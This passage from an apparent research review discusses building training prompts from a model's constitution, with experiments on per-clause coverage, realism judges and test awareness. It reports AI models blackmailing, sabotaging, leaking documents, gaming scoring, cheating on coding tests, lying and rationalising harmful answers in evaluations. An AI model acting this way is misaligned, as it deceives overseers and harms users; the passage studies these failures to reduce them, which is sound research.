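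Training prompts also don't need to resemble real requests if the model can apply what it learns more widely. What a model learned from Kutasov and colleagues' advice prompts carried over to very different tests, but what a model learned from Khursheed and colleagues' questions about gaming evaluations did not carry over to programming tasks. Developers should therefore check whether the training carries over by using separate tests that resemble real use, especially if the training prompts do not.

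Giving generated prompts the form of real requests seems worth some effort, because shortening a message is easy and rarely weakens what the model learns from it. Realistic form matters most for clauses about the manner of a response, since the user's wording often indicates what manner is appropriate.

### Checking for realism

Human review is the most direct check, and Guo and Wolfe's team used it for every prompt in their suite. Reviewers can spot a prompt that explains things no real user would bother to explain. But a reviewer who has never used a screen reader may accept a prompt that an experienced user would find absurd, so prompts for some clauses need reviewers who know the situation.

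A model can check many more prompts. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a judge that rated 998 real WildChat messages, and a model's reconstruction of each, from 1 to 5 on how much they sounded like a user. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real message won 63.2 percent of the pairs, tied in 24.9 percent and lost in 11.8 percent. This kind of judge can show whether one batch of prompts is more realistic than another, but it makes too many mistakes to decide whether to keep a single prompt.

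Judges that compare two transcripts are also affected by the order in which they see them. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to call a test transcript real when it came second in the pair. Order changed the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge called the test transcript real, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet, depending on the scenario, and by 7 to 9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results balances this out, but the results still differ from those of individual scoring. When the same judges scored transcripts one at a time, no test transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of zero. With Sonnet judging balanced pairs, the win rate was between 28 and 45 percent.

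The real messages in the comparison also have to be relevant to the clause. If the developer compares accessibility prompts with random WildChat messages, a judge could identify the generated ones because they all mention a disability. A fairer comparison would use real messages from disabled users, or hide details related to the clause.

A realism check can also send drafts back for improvement. Petri 2.0 has a classifier that stops implausible messages and requests a rewrite. Together with better scenario descriptions, this reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. But in the more realistic scenarios, the temptation came later and was surrounded by routine material, and some models missed it. The same could happen to a training prompt, so a developer should check after each rewrite that the prompt still triggers its clause.

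Giving the generator real messages to imitate may not be enough to make its prompts realistic. Kissane and colleagues tried this for single-message tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and the prompts became barely more realistic.

Alternatively, the developer can edit a real request until it triggers the clause. For example, a user might write "which of these 3 is cheapest over a year" above a pasted list of broadband offers. Adding "im on a screen reader" makes a table the wrong answer and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. The developer can use ordinary requests that need only a small change, instead of searching for the rare ones that already trigger the clause. The unedited request can also go into the set as a contrasting case.

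However, small edits can create contradictions. Adding that the user is blind makes sense if they asked what a screenshot says, but probably not if they asked "does this colour suit me?", unless the prompt explains more. Some clauses also need more than one added fact. For example, a small edit can't turn a request for broadband prices into a convincing medical emergency.

Longer conversations are also harder to use because they contain an earlier model's replies. When Li and colleagues had models replace up to nine of the final messages in real conversations, the original model still influenced the ratings. Editing the first message and discarding the rest is therefore simpler. The developer also needs permission to use the logs and has to remove personal details. Public logs avoid some of these problems but may not match the requests a particular product receives.

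Real failures are another good starting point for prompts. OpenAI turned incidents involving a long-running agent into tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in use. For the accessibility clause, a developer could collect complaints from disabled users, ask what the model had answered, and rebuild the original requests as training prompts.

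## What models learned from clause-based prompts

Writing prompts for every clause is worthwhile only if models tend not to learn clauses that have no prompts. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly by leaving two clauses out of a model's training examples.

### Clauses with no prompts

In the invented setting, the model is a dispatch clerk that assigns crews to trading voyages under a written charter. Seven clauses of the charter can determine which crew is chosen. Three set qualifications, such as having completed fewer than three voyages that week. The other four break ties, for instance in favour of the crew with fewer voyages that year. Each crew also quotes a price, but the charter never mentions cost.

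The team fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter required a crew other than the cheapest. A program generated these examples, so the team could control which clause decided each one. Five clauses decided choices in the training set. The weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks never did. The table shows how often the models then followed the charter on new assignments:

| Model | Five clauses with examples | Two clauses without examples | Two clauses without examples, after training on documents |
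|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 26% | 37% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 98% | 19% | 53% |

The documents in the last column come from midtraining, an earlier stage in which the model trained on 190 million tokens of synthetic articles, memos and posts about the charter. These documents covered all seven clauses.

The models learned the first five clauses from the examples alone. They mostly failed to learn the other two, and adding documents closed less than half of the gap. This is good evidence that a clause can go untrained when no prompt involves it, although most of the results come from a single training run.

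The charter's clauses are also unusually arbitrary. A model can't infer a weekly limit from a rule about a crew's skill. A gap in a real constitution could do less damage, because a model that has learned to adapt its answers for blind users might guess that deaf users need something similar.

The damage was worse in a second experiment, for which the team invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language with odd rules, such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. The documents covered eight rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. During fine-tuning, models of every size began using the other four rules less often. Training on some clauses can therefore weaken what a model has learned about the rest.

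### How many examples made a difference

Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ambiguous assignments, in which the cheapest crew was the one the charter required. A model can get all of these right either by following the charter or by minimising cost, so the assignments resemble prompts that don't trigger the clause they were written for.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones where the charter required a more expensive crew. The next table shows how often models that had seen no charter documents followed the charter when it conflicted with cost. All test cases concerned the five clauses used in training.

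| Model | No clear examples | 164 clear examples | 8,192 clear examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 85% | 96% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 77% | 98% |

If the 164 examples were spread evenly over the five clauses, each clause had about 33. Those examples produced between 57 and 79 percent of the models' improvement from a full set. A quota of 50 is therefore not unreasonably small, provided that all 50 prompts trigger the clause.

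Other clauses may need more examples, because there are many ways to be kind or clear, whereas each assignment has one right answer that the model gives in a single line. Model size also matters. A 4-billion-parameter model rose only from 9 to 11 percent with 164 clear examples, which the team had selected slightly differently, but reached 96 percent with the full set.

A few bad examples had just as strong an effect. After midtraining on the charter and fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured the cheapest crew instead, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Both versions of the model still answered the team's questions about the charter about equally well.

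This makes judging errors especially serious on prompts that trigger a clause. Suppose a set of 10,000 prompts includes 50 that trigger a clause on medical emergencies. If the judge consistently rewards the wrong answers to those 50, as the judges in *SpecEval* would have done with the CPR request, the other 9,950 prompts will do little to correct the mistake.

### Better prompts or better answers

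The charter examples came with correct answers, but in a realistic pipeline a model has to write or judge them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail test and the similar tests about sabotage and framing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. They fine-tuned it on several sets of conversations:

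| Training conversations | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scenarios like the tests, with ordinary well-behaved answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with better-reasoned answers | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the prompt rewrite | – | 2% |
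| Difficult advice, without the answer rewrite | – | 19% |

In the first set, a judge had removed every answer in which the model misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 correct examples, in scenarios very similar to the tests, prevented only about a third of the misbehaviour. Selecting answers with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The team thinks this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good conduct in such situations.

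For the second set, the team added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly within established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation more. In one, an AI that could falsify performance data considers its duty to be honest, the unfairness of the metric and the proper way to object. In an answer written without the instructions, the AI mostly lists the facts of a similar dilemma before declining to sabotage a rival system.

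Comparing these two sets isolates the effect of the answers fairly well, because the prompts were of the same kind. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 conversations in every set.

The difficult advice set matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. However, both its prompts and its answers differed from those in the larger set, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the prompts. Without the answer rewrite, training on the carefully written prompts barely improved the result, from 22 percent to 19 percent.

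Without the prompt rewrite, the result was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result, though the unrevised prompts already posed suitable dilemmas.

A developer using reinforcement learning doesn't write model answers, so they would put the equivalent effort into the judge and the reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with well-aligned rewards. For the accessibility clause, spending an afternoon checking which phone-plan answers the judge rates higher would probably be better than making the requests sound slightly more natural.

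The prompt can still change how much a model learns from a good answer. In one variant, the team trained the model on well-behaved answers that followed a system prompt telling it to "stop at nothing", and misbehaviour fell by more. This fits the earlier point about difficulty, that a model learns more from a good answer when the prompt makes a bad one likely.

The choice of prompts also seems to affect how far the training carries over to new situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on Anthropic's broader automated assessment of alignment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

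These results come from one company. They include no scores for individual clauses, so they cannot show which of the chosen principles the model learned or whether it became better at following the rest of the constitution.

### Results for individual rules

Khursheed and colleagues come closer to a result for each clause, because they tested most of their five rules with separate measures. Their models first trained on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution, then on the constitution questions through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table compares the trained models with the original gpt-oss-20b:

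| Rule | Test | Result after all the training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the listed cheeses | 360 choices between a listed and a disliked cheese | Almost always chose the listed one, which the original rarely did |
| Favour America | 600 choices between an American and a foreign company | Almost always chose the American one, which the original rarely did |
| Avoid harm | 313 harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems | Harmful answers fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4% |
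| Never game an evaluation | Short tasks that reveal a flawed scoring method | Gamed the scoring less often |
| Never game an evaluation | Programming tasks with tests that contradict the instructions | Cheated about as often as before |
| Be honest | Questions that pressure the model to lie | Lied about as often as before |

The short tasks include writing a thank-you note that earns points for phrases such as "grateful", so a model can score highly by stuffing the note with them. In the programming tasks, a model can pass the tests only by cheating.

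The two preferences that were new to the model showed the clearest gains. Part of that change may have come from the model being more willing to choose at all, because picking neither option counted against it. Honesty showed no lasting gain, even though the honesty rule applied to nearly every constitution question. Lying fell after the documents and fine-tuning, then returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning. The number of prompts a clause applies to is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn it.

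As a side effect, training on two of the three constitutions made gpt-oss-20b more likely to take harmful actions in a set of scenarios that included blackmail and leaking confidential documents. The original model took such actions in 2.4 percent of samples. The rate was 9.6 percent for the model whose constitution told it to follow the rules because they were assigned, and 6.5 percent for the model whose constitution gave no reasons. The third model, whose constitution based the rules on American interests, had a rate of 3.7 percent, not clearly different from the original.

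All these results combine the effects of documents and prompts. The paper also doesn't compare different numbers of questions for each rule, so the differences between rules could come from the tests, the model's earlier training or the rules themselves.

### When later training rewards the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests of this kind, compared with 60 percent for the models trained on a constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65 percent.

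The team also trained a model on a constitution without the clause against harm. It resisted about as well as the others, so the delay can't have come specifically from that clause. Without this control, the delay would have looked like evidence that the model had learned the clause.

The trained models seemed to retain their rules even when they broke them. Their reasoning before 92 percent of their harmful answers included a claim that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon." The original model's reasoning included such a claim before only 34 percent of its harmful answers.

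The other experiment trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models trained on a constitution learned to cheat too. Adding constitution questions did not reduce the cheating, even though they made up about a quarter of the text the models produced at each step. The constitution-trained models still gamed the short writing tasks about half as often as the original model.

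The cheese preference mostly persisted through this later training in both experiments, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the judge still rewarded following the constitution. Developers therefore need to keep testing each clause after later stages of training.

The reasons in the constitution made little difference to any of this, which seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' emphasis on explaining good conduct. This may be because the advice answers explained their reasons to the user, whereas Khursheed and colleagues told their model to leave its analysis out of its answers, and their judge penalised answers that cited the rules when nobody had asked why. Their experiment also used one small model, trained once for each constitution.

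### Learning a whole character

When a constitution's clauses describe a single character, a model may extend them to traits they don't mention. Maiya and colleagues tested this by measuring which traits their models tended to display. In each trial, the system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge read the response and decided which trait the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such responses to rank about 150 traits with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.

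The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the constitution for the loving persona. The models also moved away from opposing traits. For example, the constitutions for the loving persona and for one devoted to human flourishing made models less inclined to be arrogant, although both describe only desired behaviour.

With the dispatch charter, by contrast, models learned little about the missing clauses. This makes sense because kindness makes arrogance less likely, whereas a skill requirement doesn't imply a weekly limit. A developer could perhaps set smaller quotas for clauses that describe related traits and use more prompts for clauses unrelated to the others.

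The new personas were also fairly robust. The researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then had a classifier try to recognise the persona from the response. On average, the trained models stayed in character better than models given only a system prompt or models steered by altering their internal activity.

But some of this robustness came from a later training stage. In one test, each model answered "Tell me more" in a conversation that its untrained version had begun. The classifier recognised the personas with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.84 (1 is perfect) after the stage that used clause-based prompts, and 0.86 to 0.95 after the later stage. The later stage used 10,000 responses to ten prompts asking the model to reflect on itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. Questions about a model's own character may therefore help once it has learned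 the behaviour, though the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of the conversations.

In describing their method, Maiya and colleagues claim that tailored prompts greatly reduced the data their models needed, but none of their main experiments compares training with and without those prompts. The claim is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a measured reduction. The same model also served as both the teacher and the judge of traits, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as evaluators may introduce bias and circularity.

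### Documents instead of prompts

Training on documents about a constitution needs no user prompts, so it could avoid the coverage problem. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on conversations by turning each document into a conversation, in which a user asked about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replied with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it, but the difference was less clear on open-ended questions.

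The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that training on the same facts as chat answers might teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. However, these conversations all used restating prompts, so the results don't show how documents compare with prompts that trigger a clause.

Training on a large set of documents and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The team's corpus grew to more than 300 million tokens, about a hundred times as much text as the difficult advice set. The two experiments used different starting models and measures, so this comparison is only a rough guide to their relative efficiency.

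The documents in the dispatch experiments worked partly because they contained examples. Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples in one model's documents with general descriptions. After fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, that model followed the charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a model that had seen the examples and 22 percent for one that had seen no charter documents. When they removed only the examples for the two clauses missing from fine-tuning, the models' gains on those clauses shrank too. A developer who relies on documents may therefore still need to write situations for each clause, as examples within the documents.

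The effect of documents also depends on the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In the dispatch setting, after reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, the documents had little effect on the choices of a model that answered without reasoning first. A model that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

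Documents seem most useful for teaching the model what the constitution contains, and prompts seem most useful for teaching it to act on that content. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, advice conversations and reinforcement learning added to one another.

### The evidence on quotas themselves

None of these experiments compares a training set that has quotas to an ordinary mix of prompts of the same size. The dispatch experiment compares clauses with many examples to clauses with none, which supports having a minimum per clause but doesn't show where to set it. The experiments with 164 clear examples give a rough idea of how few can work in one simple setting, but they don't test whether every clause should get the same number.

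A direct test would need three training sets. For a constitution with 49 clauses, each set could contain 2,450 prompts:

- ordinary user requests
- prompts written from the constitution, with the generator free to choose the clauses
- prompts written from the constitution, with 50 for each clause

The starting model, judge and amount of training would stay the same. The difference between the first two sets would show the value of writing prompts from the constitution, and the difference between the last two would show the value of the quota.

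The developer would then test every clause on new prompts from a different source. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a clause's failure rate from 40 to 20 percent, the developer would need about 80 test prompts for each model, or roughly 4,000 for all 49 clauses. The developer would also need to report the rare clauses separately, because quotas on a fixed budget shift prompts from common clauses to rare ones, and the overall average could stay the same even if the quotas worked as intended.
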